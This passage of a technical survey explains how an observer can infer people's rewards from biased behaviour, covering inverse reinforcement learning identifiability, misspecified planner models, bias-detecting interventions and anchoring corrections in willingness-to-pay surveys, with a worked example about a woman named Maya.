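The ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies as long as the environment stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that an observer can treat the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward and still get the right difference in value between any two policies. For Maya, these logarithms are −0.05 for walking on and −3.05 for the donut. Always walking on is therefore worth 3 more than always taking the donut, whether she loves the meal or the street.

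Not knowing whether Maya loved the meal or the street becomes a problem when something changes, such as the café closing for good. She would then take the donut if she loved the meal, but still walk if she loved the street.

An unknown noise level also makes the scale of the rewards ambiguous. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in games between two noisy players and resolves it by assuming the overall size of the rewards. If the assumed size is five times too large, the estimated noise is also five times too large, but the relative importance of the different rewards is still right. Stated prices have a natural scale if we assume that each £1 paid reduces the buyer's reward by one unit.

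### Assumptions that economists use

Economists usually deal with potential shaping by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang credits the classic identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and calls the action with the known reward an "anchor action", a term unrelated to anchoring bias.

Suppose the observer assumes that walking has a reward of 0 and that Maya could also leave the café without eating, for a reward of 0. How often she leaves then shows that the meal is worth 10. If the observer also knows that γ = 0.9, walking on must have a Q-value of 9. Subtracting the difference of 3 gives the donut's reward of 6. (In practice this would take a great deal of data, since with β = 1 she would leave the café about once in 22,000 visits.)

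If the observer assumes the wrong reward for the known action, the other inferred rewards will be wrong too. Suppose the walk is tiring and its true reward is −1. Walking on is then better than the donut by only 2, and the observer will infer a reward of 7 for the donut instead of 6. The model still fits Maya's behaviour perfectly, but Rawat and Rust warn that such a model can mispredict behaviour in new circumstances. The assumption is more plausible in a study they describe of people reading serialised fiction, where the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero.

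The calculation also needs the discount factor. Economists often assume a value, but according to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 how certain restrictions on the reward function can identify the discount factor. An *exclusion restriction*, for example, assumes that some circumstance affects a person's future but not their present reward.

Suppose the café sometimes has a special, which Maya can see from the corner. Her choices inside the café show that the special is worth 4 more to her than the usual meal. On days with the special, her log-odds of walking on rise by 3.6. If the special doesn't affect how much she enjoys the walk or the donut, γ must be 3.6/4 = 0.9.

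Treating an anchor as irrelevant is a stronger assumption of the same kind, because it allows the anchor to affect only Maya's planner, while the special is allowed to affect her reward later on. In both cases, the observer can interpret the change in her behaviour only after ruling out one possible explanation for it.

The observer also has to know what Maya believes. Economists typically assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can estimate those probabilities from data, but the assumption excludes many biases from the start. If the café is open on 60% of days and Maya plans as if it were open on 79%, an observer who assumes rational expectations will put the meal's reward at 13.2 instead of 10. (For tennis players, who plainly want to win the game, researchers have inferred the beliefs instead.)

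### Watching people in several environments

The closed café suggests a way to avoid some of these assumptions. If the donut has a reward of 6 and the café is open, Maya's choices show that

(reward for the walk) + 0.9 × (reward for the meal) = 9.

On a day when she knows the café is closed, her choices between the walk and the donut show the reward for the walk alone. Choices from both kinds of day together give both rewards, provided the walk is equally pleasant on both.

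Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can determine a reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, from the policies of two agents who share it but face sufficiently different transition probabilities. Different discount factors can have the same effect. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two and three environments, and for two agents who differ only in discount factor.

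If the environments differ only slightly, a small error in the observer's estimates can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the observer's estimate of how much Maya's log-odds change between two environments is off by 0.1. If the café is always open in one environment and always closed in the other, the estimate of the meal's reward is off by 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. If the café is instead open 95% of the time in the second environment, the estimate is off by 0.1/0.045 = 2.2. Cao and colleagues also note that the equations may have a unique solution that is still very sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies.

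An observer who can choose the environments can learn even more about the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can set any transition probabilities can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, using a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the observer can pick only from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

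All these results assume that the observer knows the planner. Without that knowledge, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, no matter how many environments the observer sees.

### Impatient people

Knowing a biased planner exactly is not always enough either. Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of naive and sophisticated planners with Boltzmann noise determines the reward function only up to a version of potential shaping specific to each planner. The exact ambiguity for resolute planners is still open. Potential shaping never changes what the person should do if they discount exponentially, but if they discount in any other way, it can change what would be best for them under exponential discounting.

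Their gym example can illustrate this. Suppose two people are both naive and both discount by 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay, but have different rewards:

| | Eager member | Reluctant member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the later benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Apparent value of joining | 1 | 1 |
| Apparent value of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
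| Value of exercising with γ = 0.9 | 11 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0 to both. The eager member expects to exercise when she joins, while the reluctant member just enjoys joining. At the gym, both see exercising as slightly worse than going home, so they behave identically, even when they make random errors. But if the right way to weigh their interests is to discount by 0.9 per step, only the eager member should exercise.

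More observations of the same kind would not help tell the two people apart, but observing a different choice might. Offering both people the benefits of exercise without the exercise would quickly reveal the difference between them.

Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in almost every environment where behaviour eventually ends, whatever the true rewards. The main exception is when the two ways of discounting agree about the first step, and even then the problem can occur in some environments. An observer can therefore know exactly how impatient someone is and still be unable to work out what they would do if they were patient.

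### Biased users and misleading environments

Most of these results take the bias as given and describe what the observer can learn about the reward. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy and colleagues study whether an AI system can detect the bias itself from a user's choices.

Their user faces a *multi-armed bandit*, a set of options that each succeed with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose Maya picks one of four lunch stalls each day, and each lunch is either good or bad. For each stall, she has a probability distribution over how often its lunches are good, which she updates by Bayes' rule after eating there. To choose a stall, she draws one random value from each distribution and goes to the stall with the highest draw. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, leads her to explore at first and settle on a stall later. The observer sees where she eats but not whether the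 lunch was good or what she thought of it.

A *static bias* distorts her perception in a way that doesn't depend on what she believes. Suppose she perceives a good lunch as good with probability 0.75, and a bad lunch as good with probability 0.15. At a stall where 60% of lunches are good, she perceives

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 51%

of them as good. The same calculation for the other stalls, with the numbers from one of the simulations, gives this table.

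| | Stall 1 | Stall 2 | Stall 3 | Stall 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunches that are good | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Lunches that Maya perceives as good | 27% | 45% | 51% | 36% |

Now suppose that Omar has no bias but lives in a town where the stalls really do serve good lunches 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. He and Maya start with the same beliefs, so on the first day he is as likely as she is to choose any given stall. Whichever stall they visit, they are equally likely to think the lunch was good. Any given set of experiences is therefore equally probable for both and leaves them with the same beliefs, so the same argument applies on every later day.

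Omar is unbiased and Maya is biased, but no rule that uses only their choices can distinguish them. A rule that wrongly calls Omar biased with probability q also calls Maya biased with probability q, so it misclassifies her with probability 1 − q. At least one of these error rates is 50% or more. In simulations of six bandits, each with 20,000 histories of 500 choices, a trained classifier identified the biased users between 49.5% and 50.3% of the time.

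In this example the bias is fairly harmless, because Maya still ranks the stalls correctly. Biechy and colleagues also simulate a user who perceives 30% of successes and 80% of failures as successes. With that bias, Maya would think stall 1 served good lunches 70% of the time and stall 3 only 50%, so she would come to favour stall 1, which is the worst. An observer who took her choices at face value would conclude that stall 1 was the best.

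The theorem is about confusing a bias with an environment, not with a value. The observer knows that everyone in the model wants good lunches, and could tell Maya from Omar if they could check the quality of the food.

### Interventions that expose confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* is a tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In the model, Maya always perceives a good lunch correctly, but perceives a bad one as bad with probability at most

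C(1 − m)ᵖ,

where m is how often she expects that stall's lunches to be good, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. With C = 1, p = 2 and m = 0.9, she recognises at most 1% of bad lunches. Each one she misses raises m and makes the next even easier to miss.

Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has some chance of eating at a worse stall for ever if her initial beliefs make it unlikely that any other stall is almost perfect. They also simulated users who initially favoured an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the user got stuck on the initial favourite and became increasingly certain that it would succeed. After 1,000 choices, the biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones.

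An observer can use the same stubbornness to identify the bias. The observer makes the user choose an option that fails many times in a row, then lets the user choose freely. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches to another option, while a biased user misses most of them and chooses the same one again. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough and the bias is strong enough, a finite run of failures lets the observer identify the type of user from a single free choice, with as small an error as the observer likes. If the observer can't force the user to keep choosing an option, it can make the option fail whenever the user picks it and see how long the user keeps picking it.

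The next table shows how many rounds these tests took to identify 95% of simulated users correctly. The users began with an expected success rate of 5/6. The second column gives the chance that a biased user recognises the first failure, assuming p = 2 throughout.

| C | First failure recognised | Rounds with forced choices | Rounds with free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 16.1 | 27.0 |
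| 3 | 8% | 18.0 | 33.9 |
| 4 | 11% | 23.7 | Not reached in 600 |

For the strongest bias, the proof guarantees success within 260 rounds, and the test is much faster than that. But a user with this bias recognises the first failure only about 3 times in 10,000, which is closer to blindness than to what most people call a bias. With these starting beliefs, the proof no longer applies if the user recognises that failure more than about 1 time in 400. In the simulations, the test still works for weaker biases, at least up to a point.

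The test with free choices is slower but gives an unbiased user fewer failures, an average of 9.6 instead of 16.1 for the strongest bias.

### Where intervention fails

Making options fail does not expose some static biases. Suppose Maya overlooks a quarter of good lunches but never mistakes a bad lunch for a good one. If the observer arranges a bad lunch, Maya and the corresponding unbiased user both perceive it as bad and learn the same thing from it. Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of failures can separate these two users, even if the observer also forces their choices.

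If Maya sometimes perceives bad lunches as good, as in the table of stalls, arranged failures do affect her and Omar differently. The proof doesn't show how quickly the difference would become visible. The researchers also leave open which interventions would work best and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, also served as the observer in the test. Given only a list of choices, it did no better than chance at identifying biased users. When it was also told which outcomes the experimenter had forced to fail, its yes-or-no answers were at most 68% correct, but its confidence scores ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time. The model also showed something like the bias itself. When it played a user and was told that an option had a strong record, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes.

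Nobody has yet run the test on people. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive in a real product, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Real people might also stay with a failing option for reasons the model leaves out, such as habit or loyalty. If Maya keeps returning to a bad stall because she likes the owner, the test will misclassify her as biased.

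### Applying this to anchoring

Anchored prices pose a problem much like the one in the proof about static bias. If Maya always sees £10 first, she states the same price for the paperback as an unbiased person who values it at £4.40. If the anchor never changes, or the observer has no record of it, collecting more prices will not help the observer tell the two apart.

The run of failures works for confirmation bias because that bias distorts how people learn from outcomes. Anchoring needs no outcomes, so it requires a different test. The general strategy is still to change something that affects only a biased person, and this is much easier to do for anchoring. An observer can show Maya a different number and see whether her price changes, without making anything go wrong for her.

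The method also needs little data. With w = 0.3, moving the anchor from £0 to £10 raises Maya's price by £3 on average. If her answers vary around their average with a standard deviation of £2, about seven prices after each anchor give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The prices would have to be independent, however, so the method is better suited to estimating the average w of many people than Maya's own.

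Disclosure may be a harder problem. A considerate assistant would tell Maya that the number is random, but people in the wine experiment almost completely ignored a price they knew was random. If people respond mainly to numbers that might be informative, a test that discloses the randomness could find no anchoring in someone even though ordinary price tags influence them every day.

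## Errors from a wrong bias model, and attempts to learn the bias

An observer who has measured how far anchors move Maya's prices still has only an approximate planner. Her anchoring weight may vary from book to book, the linear formula may be wrong, and she may have other biases that nobody has tested for. Skalse and Abate argue that nobody will realistically build a model of human behaviour without any such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The practical question is therefore how far an error in the assumed planner distorts the inferred reward.

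### Biased people treated as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues used simulated people to measure the errors that a wrong bias model causes, because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true one. Experimenters could ask real people what they value, but they would have to interpret the answers, and a wrong assumption about bias there would make the comparison unreliable.

They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each of these rewards could take four values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. For each bias, at a range of strengths, they simulated behaviour lasting 3, 15 or 30 steps and then applied Bayes' rule exactly. Their score was the *log loss*,

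−log P(true R | behaviour),

averaged over many simulations. Lower is better, and an observer who is certain of the right answer scores 0. An observer who learns nothing and gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores log 64, or 4.16.

The score depended heavily on the planner the observer assumed. Treating every biased person as merely noisy, with a Boltzmann planner at β = 10, hurt the score far more than the biases did when the observer modelled them correctly. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

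Evidence can be worse than no evidence when an observer assumes the wrong planner, because it makes the observer confident in a wrong conclusion. If Maya likes the café but takes a donut every day out of myopia, an initially undecided observer who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 will misread her choices. After five days, the observer's log loss rises from 0.69 to 14.8.

A roughly correct planner was often good enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed plain noise. Confusing the two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short horizon, also did less harm than ignoring myopia.

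For Maya's price of £4.40 after a £10 anchor, too, any assumed anchor weight above 0 and below 0.46 gives a closer estimate of her £2 value than ignoring the anchor does.

### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues also found that some biases help an observer who models them correctly. Suppose the café meal is worth either 10 or 16 to Maya, and the donut is worth 6.

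| Maya's planner | If the meal is worth 10 | If the meal is worth 16 | What one choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, γ = 0.9 | Walks on (9 against 6) | Walks on (14.4 against 6) | Nothing |
| Myopic, γ = 0.5 | Takes the donut (5 against 6) | Walks on (8 against 6) | Which value is right |

*Mutual information* measures this difference. It is the observer's uncertainty about the reward beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the policy:

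I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π),

where H is entropy, measured here in bits. If the two values start out equally likely, the observer begins with one bit of uncertainty. The optimal policy is the same for both values, so it provides 0 bits, while the myopic policy provides the whole bit. Myopia costs Maya some reward when the meal is worth 10, but it makes her behaviour depend on how much she likes the meal.

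Random mistakes can be informative for the same reason. With Boltzmann noise at β = 1, Maya takes the donut about one day in 21 if the meal is worth 10, and about one day in 4,400 if it is worth 16. Chan and colleagues prove that in simple choices like this one, an optimal person's choices may reveal nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann person's exact policy reveals it completely, no matter how many candidate rewards there are. But the observer has to know β, and may have to watch for years to estimate how often such rare mistakes happen.

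In the random decision problems, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which an observer who correctly modelled the bias learned more from the biased person than from an optimal one. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) was the most informative. The illusion of control formula with n = 0.1 came second, though this setting produces the opposite of that illusion, because the person treats likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable. These were the best settings for each bias, and many other settings made inference harder.

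A driving simulation gave a similar result. The driver wanted to merge between two cars, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so watching them reduced the observer's initial uncertainty of 1.39 nats by only 0.004. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.70, because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake the car in front. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

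Anchoring can also make a choice more informative. Suppose a book costs £3 and is worth either £1 or £2 to Maya. Without anchoring, she refuses it in both cases. With w = 0.3, she starts buying once the anchor passes £5.33 if the book is worth £2, or £7.67 if it is worth £1, so an observer who varies the anchor can tell which value is correct. But the observer has to know w. An observer who assumed w = 0.2 and saw her switch at £5.33 would infer that the book is worth £2.42 to her.

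### Which mismatches do no harm

Simulations cover only the biases that somebody thought to simulate. Skalse and Abate instead ask, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which differences between the assumed planner and the true one are harmless. They give the observer unlimited data. The person's true planner, g, turns the true reward R into a policy, and the observer looks for a reward R̂ that would produce the same policy under the assumed planner, f:

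f(R̂) = g(R).

They use two standards for a harmless mismatch. The weaker one requires R̂ to have the same optimal policies as R. The stricter one requires R̂ to rank all policies in the same order as R.

| Assumed planner | Finds the right optimal policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | There is no mismatch | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann | The person takes the best actions most often | The person differs only in β |
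| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | The person differs only in how much they value varied choices |

An observer who assumes optimality treats every action a person takes as a best action and every action they never take as worse. Any other planner breaks this rule for at least some reward functions, and the observer is then wrong about what is best. Even when the assumption is correct, the observer cannot always learn how the person ranks the options they don't choose. If Maya always walks on to the café, her behaviour does not show whether she would rather have a donut or go hungry.

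The Boltzmann planner is more tolerant because it gives every action some probability, and the observer infers the best action from how often each is chosen. Suppose Maya chooses the café on 80% of days, a noodle shop on 15% and a donut on 5%, although she actually prefers donuts to noodles. The observer will correctly conclude that she likes the café best, but will also conclude that she prefers noodles to donuts. That mistake matters when the café is closed.

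Skalse and Abate prove that, if every action has some chance of happening, a Boltzmann observer finds the right optimal policies for all reward functions if and only if the best actions are always the ones the person takes most often. For the stricter standard, the person must follow the Boltzmann formula with the same β in every state, but the observer can be wrong about its value.

This tolerance helps much more with noise than with bias. The myopic Maya most often takes the donut, although the café is better for her. The anchored Maya most often states £4.40 for a book worth £2. In both cases her most common action is a mistake, so the theorem gives the observer no guarantee.

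### Small errors in the discount factor and the environment

Even the Boltzmann planner, which tolerates some errors, needs the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either can lead to the wrong optimal policy, but they presumed that a small error would leave the inferred reward similar to the true one.

Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), showed that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are typically about 0.5 apart. For almost any planner with exponential discounting, they prove that if the assumed discount factor γ is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function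 can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

Their proof uses potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing behaviour. Suppose Maya's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes it is 0.89. The right-hand column gives one reward function the observer could infer from her choices.

| | Maya's true rewards | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 6 | 6 |
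| Walk | 0 | 899 |
| Café meal | 10 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of walking on, γ = 0.89 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Advantage of walking on, γ = 0.9 | 3 | −7 |

Maya's behaviour shows that walking on is better by 3. With γ = 0.89, the inferred rewards reproduce this difference exactly. But an assistant that used them with the correct γ would wrongly buy her a donut. The inferred rewards include a large positive value for the walk and a large negative value for the meal. These nearly cancel at γ = 0.89, but changing γ by 0.01 shifts the comparison by 10 points.

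Errors about the environment cause the same problem when rewards depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves. Another could take away 1 point for moving straight right and give 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per step to the right, so with matching rewards for the other directions they produce identical behaviour. On a floor that is not slippery, someone with the first reward function would go right, while someone with the second would go left if moving straight left earned a point. The theorem shows that a smaller difference between the assumed floor and the real one can also cause this problem.

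They also prove that small, arbitrary changes to the policy can reverse the inferred preferences under any planner that responds smoothly to rewards. This happens most easily when two options are nearly tied. If Maya likes the café better than the donut by 0.01, she walks on 50.25% of the time at β = 1. If she likes the donut better by the same amount, she walks on 49.75% of the time. These two reward functions are as far apart as possible, although she would lose only 0.01 per meal if an assistant confused them. This is because the distance measures her loss as a share of what is at stake, however small the stakes are.

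The discount example is more worrying because the assistant's mistake loses Maya 3 points, but it requires strange reward values. If the observer limits every reward to between −20 and 20, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the comparison by at most 0.2, which is too little to reverse it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among them. They also acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single problematic pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee.

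### When a better planner guarantees a better estimate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more hopeful analysis in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a few unknown numbers, θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the behaviour most probable. They measure the error in the assumed planner by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the person's actions are under the true planner than under the assumed one. It is zero when the two planners match.

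They first show that when actions can vary continuously, as prices can, a planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one could have produced the same data from a very different reward. The squared error in θ can exceed half its largest possible value.

To prove this, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves just as the observer expects, except for an extra preference for actions within a narrow range around each one in the data. For instance, someone who thinks a book is worthless might, for no apparent reason, like to state a price of exactly £9.37. An observer who saw that price would conclude that the person valued the book highly. The range can be so narrow that the preference hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, but then the person would also hardly ever produce the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

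They then prove that under two conditions, a better planner does guarantee a better estimate. There must be a single best-fitting θ, and both planners must be *strongly log-concave* in θ, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as θ changes. The average squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × (KL divergence).

Roughly, log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

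Anchored prices satisfy both conditions if the linear model holds with bell-shaped noise. Suppose the observer ignores anchoring and infers £4.40 for Maya's £2 book. The noise variance, σ², cancels out:

- The KL divergence is 2.40²/(2σ²), because her average price is £2.40 higher than the observer expects.
- The curvature c is 0.7²/σ², because each extra £1 of value raises her price by 70p.
- The bound on the squared error is therefore 2.40²/0.7², which allows an error of up to £3.43.

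The actual error of £2.40 is within the bound. If w were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the bound would fall to £0.89 and the actual error to £0.80. So for a single stated price, a small mistake about anchoring causes only a small mistake about value.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for particular biases, including a wrong discount factor, but the bound for a wrong discount factor can be extremely loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, the bound is 36, while the actual divergence for Maya's choice at the corner is about 0.0002.

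Their experiments support the hopeful result. In three small grids, simulated people either underestimated the risk of slipping or were myopic. Small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the observer had to infer where the landing pad was from how somebody flew.

Using real behaviour, Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal flying therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. Estimates of the intended landing site improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the imitation into the assumed planner.

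This blending moved the assumed planner directly towards the correct one, whereas a researcher who replaces one wrong theory of behaviour with another may not get any closer. The unknown reward was also a single number in every experiment, so large rewards could not cancel out as they do in the example of the walk and the meal.

Skalse and Abate criticise the theory, arguing that most real problems have many best-fitting reward functions, that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity usually holds, and that two sets of rewards can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge similar limitations.

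The theorems are consistent with one another because they allow different sets of rewards. If any reward function is possible, an observer can explain the effect of a tiny error in the planner with enormous rewards that nearly cancel. That explanation is unavailable if the reward is a single price or one of Chan and colleagues' 64 modest candidates. An observer who can credibly restrict the rewards therefore has some protection against small errors in the planner, but not against large ones, such as treating a strongly myopic person as merely noisy.

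### Learning the planner as a neural network

Researchers could try to learn the bias model instead of choosing it by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) represents the planner as a *value iteration network*, a neural network that takes a map and the rewards on it and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate the steps of value iteration but can learn to do them differently, as a biased person might.

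Training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. The same technique can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's output matches the observed behaviour.

The impossibility theorem rules out learning both a person's reward function and their way of planning from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They tried two algorithms. Both assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and each makes one further assumption.

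When the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, the algorithm trains the planner on those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.

*Near-optimal start.* The observer knows none of the rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. The algorithm trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents and uses it to make a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and this guess together to fit the person's behaviour.

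The researchers tested both algorithms on simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewards. They simulated six kinds of people (optimal, myopic, overconfident, underconfident, and naive or sophisticated about their own impatience), each with and without Boltzmann noise, for twelve in total. Each test used 8,000 observed policies, and the algorithm with known rewards received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

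The table shows the share of the maximum possible true reward that an agent earned by planning optimally with the inferred rewards. In the two "assumed" columns, the network learned to imitate optimal or Boltzmann agents and never adapted to the person. In the last column, a nearly exact version of optimal planning replaces the network.

| Person observed | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Known rewards | Near-optimal start | Exact planner |
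|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But for optimal people, the exact planner reached 98.1%, while the networks that learned from behaviour reached about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision hurt performance more than its flexibility helped.

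I think their full results are more favorable to learning than that conclusion. The exact planner did very well with people who made no random errors, but it earned only 8.7% with people who were merely noisy, and it averaged less overall than both learning algorithms. An exact planner with the right noise level might have beaten all of them, but the published table does not include one.

The near-optimal start was essential. When the algorithm trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet for optimal people, this version correctly predicted 72.4% of actions on new maps with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. It had found a planner and rewards that together explained the behaviour but were almost useless separately, which is the failure described by the impossibility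 theorem.

### Tasks with known rewards and anchoring

To learn a planner for anchoring with known rewards, the observer needs prices from people whose valuations are already known. Experimenters can invent a good and tell each participant how much cash they will receive for it, as Lusk and colleagues did in their auction study. They could then show participants an irrelevant number and measure how far the stated price moves from the cash value.

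The assumption that people plan the same way in both kinds of task is a problem. Someone who knows that a token is worth exactly $6 has little reason to be influenced by a random number, so the observer might measure an anchoring weight close to zero and then wrongly apply it when the person values an unfamiliar bottle of wine. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

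The other algorithm assumes that people are nearly optimal. This assumption would favour the explanation that a person likes staying near the anchor, as Nora does, over the explanation that they are biased, as Maya is, unless the observer rules out such a taste.

### What has improved since 2019

The most direct successor is the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, which drops the planner and infers reward directly from behaviour. One neural network summarises the task from a few recordings of behaviour, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of any state. The states with known rewards need not be ones the person visited, so researchers can choose them to cover the situations in which a machine will later act.

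This method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, although it has no built-in knowledge of planning. It also worked on simulated robot arms that reach for objects or pick them up and move them. The 2019 method had been used only on small grids. Even when the demonstrations were very poor, the inferred rewards were about as accurate as the demonstrations allowed.

The imprecise neural planner is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least when many examples with known rewards are available. Learning the bias still requires those examples, and nobody has a list of true valuations for wine or second-hand books to train on.

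*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several imperfect people who share a reward function. It finds the set of reward functions compatible with each person's level of skill and keeps only those that appear in every set. This method needs neither the list of rewards nor a detailed model of behaviour.

A similar calculation is possible for anchored prices. Suppose Maya and a friend value a book equally, and the observer assumes only that neither loses more than 29p on average under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Maya states £4.40 after seeing £10, so the value is between £2.00 and £6.80. Her friend states £1.40 after seeing £0, so it is at most £3.80. The observer can therefore place the shared value between £2.00 and £3.80 without knowing the anchoring weight. If both had seen £10 and stated £4.40, however, the second price would not have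 narrowed the range. The limit on their losses is also an assumption about how biased they are.

Other researchers learn only part of the planner. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, learn weights for what a driver notices. This approach is close to the middle ground that Shah and colleagues recommended between a fixed bias and a planner that can learn anything. It needs far less data than a general neural network, but it can find only the kind of bias that the researchers built into it.

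Most of these methods also assume that people's biases stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality treats their policies as fixed, even though people improve with practice. Suppose an observer correctly learns that Maya's anchoring weight is 0.3, and she later realises that high price tags have been making her overpay. She stops responding to them and states a value of £2 for the paperback after seeing a price of £10. If the observer still corrects for the old bias, it would conclude that the book is worth −£1.43 to her.

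## Estimating valuations from anchored prices and comparisons

Economists have been correcting real people's valuations for anchoring since the 1990s, mostly in *contingent valuation* surveys, which ask what people would pay for goods that nobody sells, such as cleaner air. Few people have ever had to name a price for such a good, so an official US panel recommended in 1993 that surveys ask whether people would pay a particular amount, as in a referendum (Burone and Leitner, 2025, *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*).

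If a person agrees to pay £20 for a good, this shows only that the good is worth more than £20 to them. To learn more, many surveys ask a second question, with a higher amount after a yes and a lower one after a no, but by then the first amount has given the person an anchor.

### The starting-point correction

Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed a correction based on the linear anchoring model. Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper (2005) set out the mechanism in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*. The person answers the first question by comparing the underlying value, v, with the first amount, b₁. The person answers the second by comparing (1 − w)v + wb₁ with the second amount, b₂, and so says yes only if

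v > b₁ + (b₂ − b₁)/(1 − w).

Suppose a survey interviewer asks Maya whether she would pay £20 a year to clean up a river. If she says yes, the interviewer then asks about £30, and if she says no, about £10. If w = 0.3, she accepts £30 only if the clean river is worth more than £20 + £10/0.7 ≈ £34.29 to her. The table shows what each pair of answers implies about the river's value to her.

| Answers | Her value if w = 0 | Her value if w = 0.3 |
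|---|---|---|
| Yes to £20, yes to £30 | Above £30 | Above £34.29 |
| Yes to £20, no to £30 | £20 to £30 | £20 to £34.29 |
| No to £20, yes to £10 | £10 to £20 | £5.71 to £20 |
| No to £20, no to £10 | Below £10 | Below £5.71 |

These ranges give the likelihood. If people's values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a yes followed by a no is

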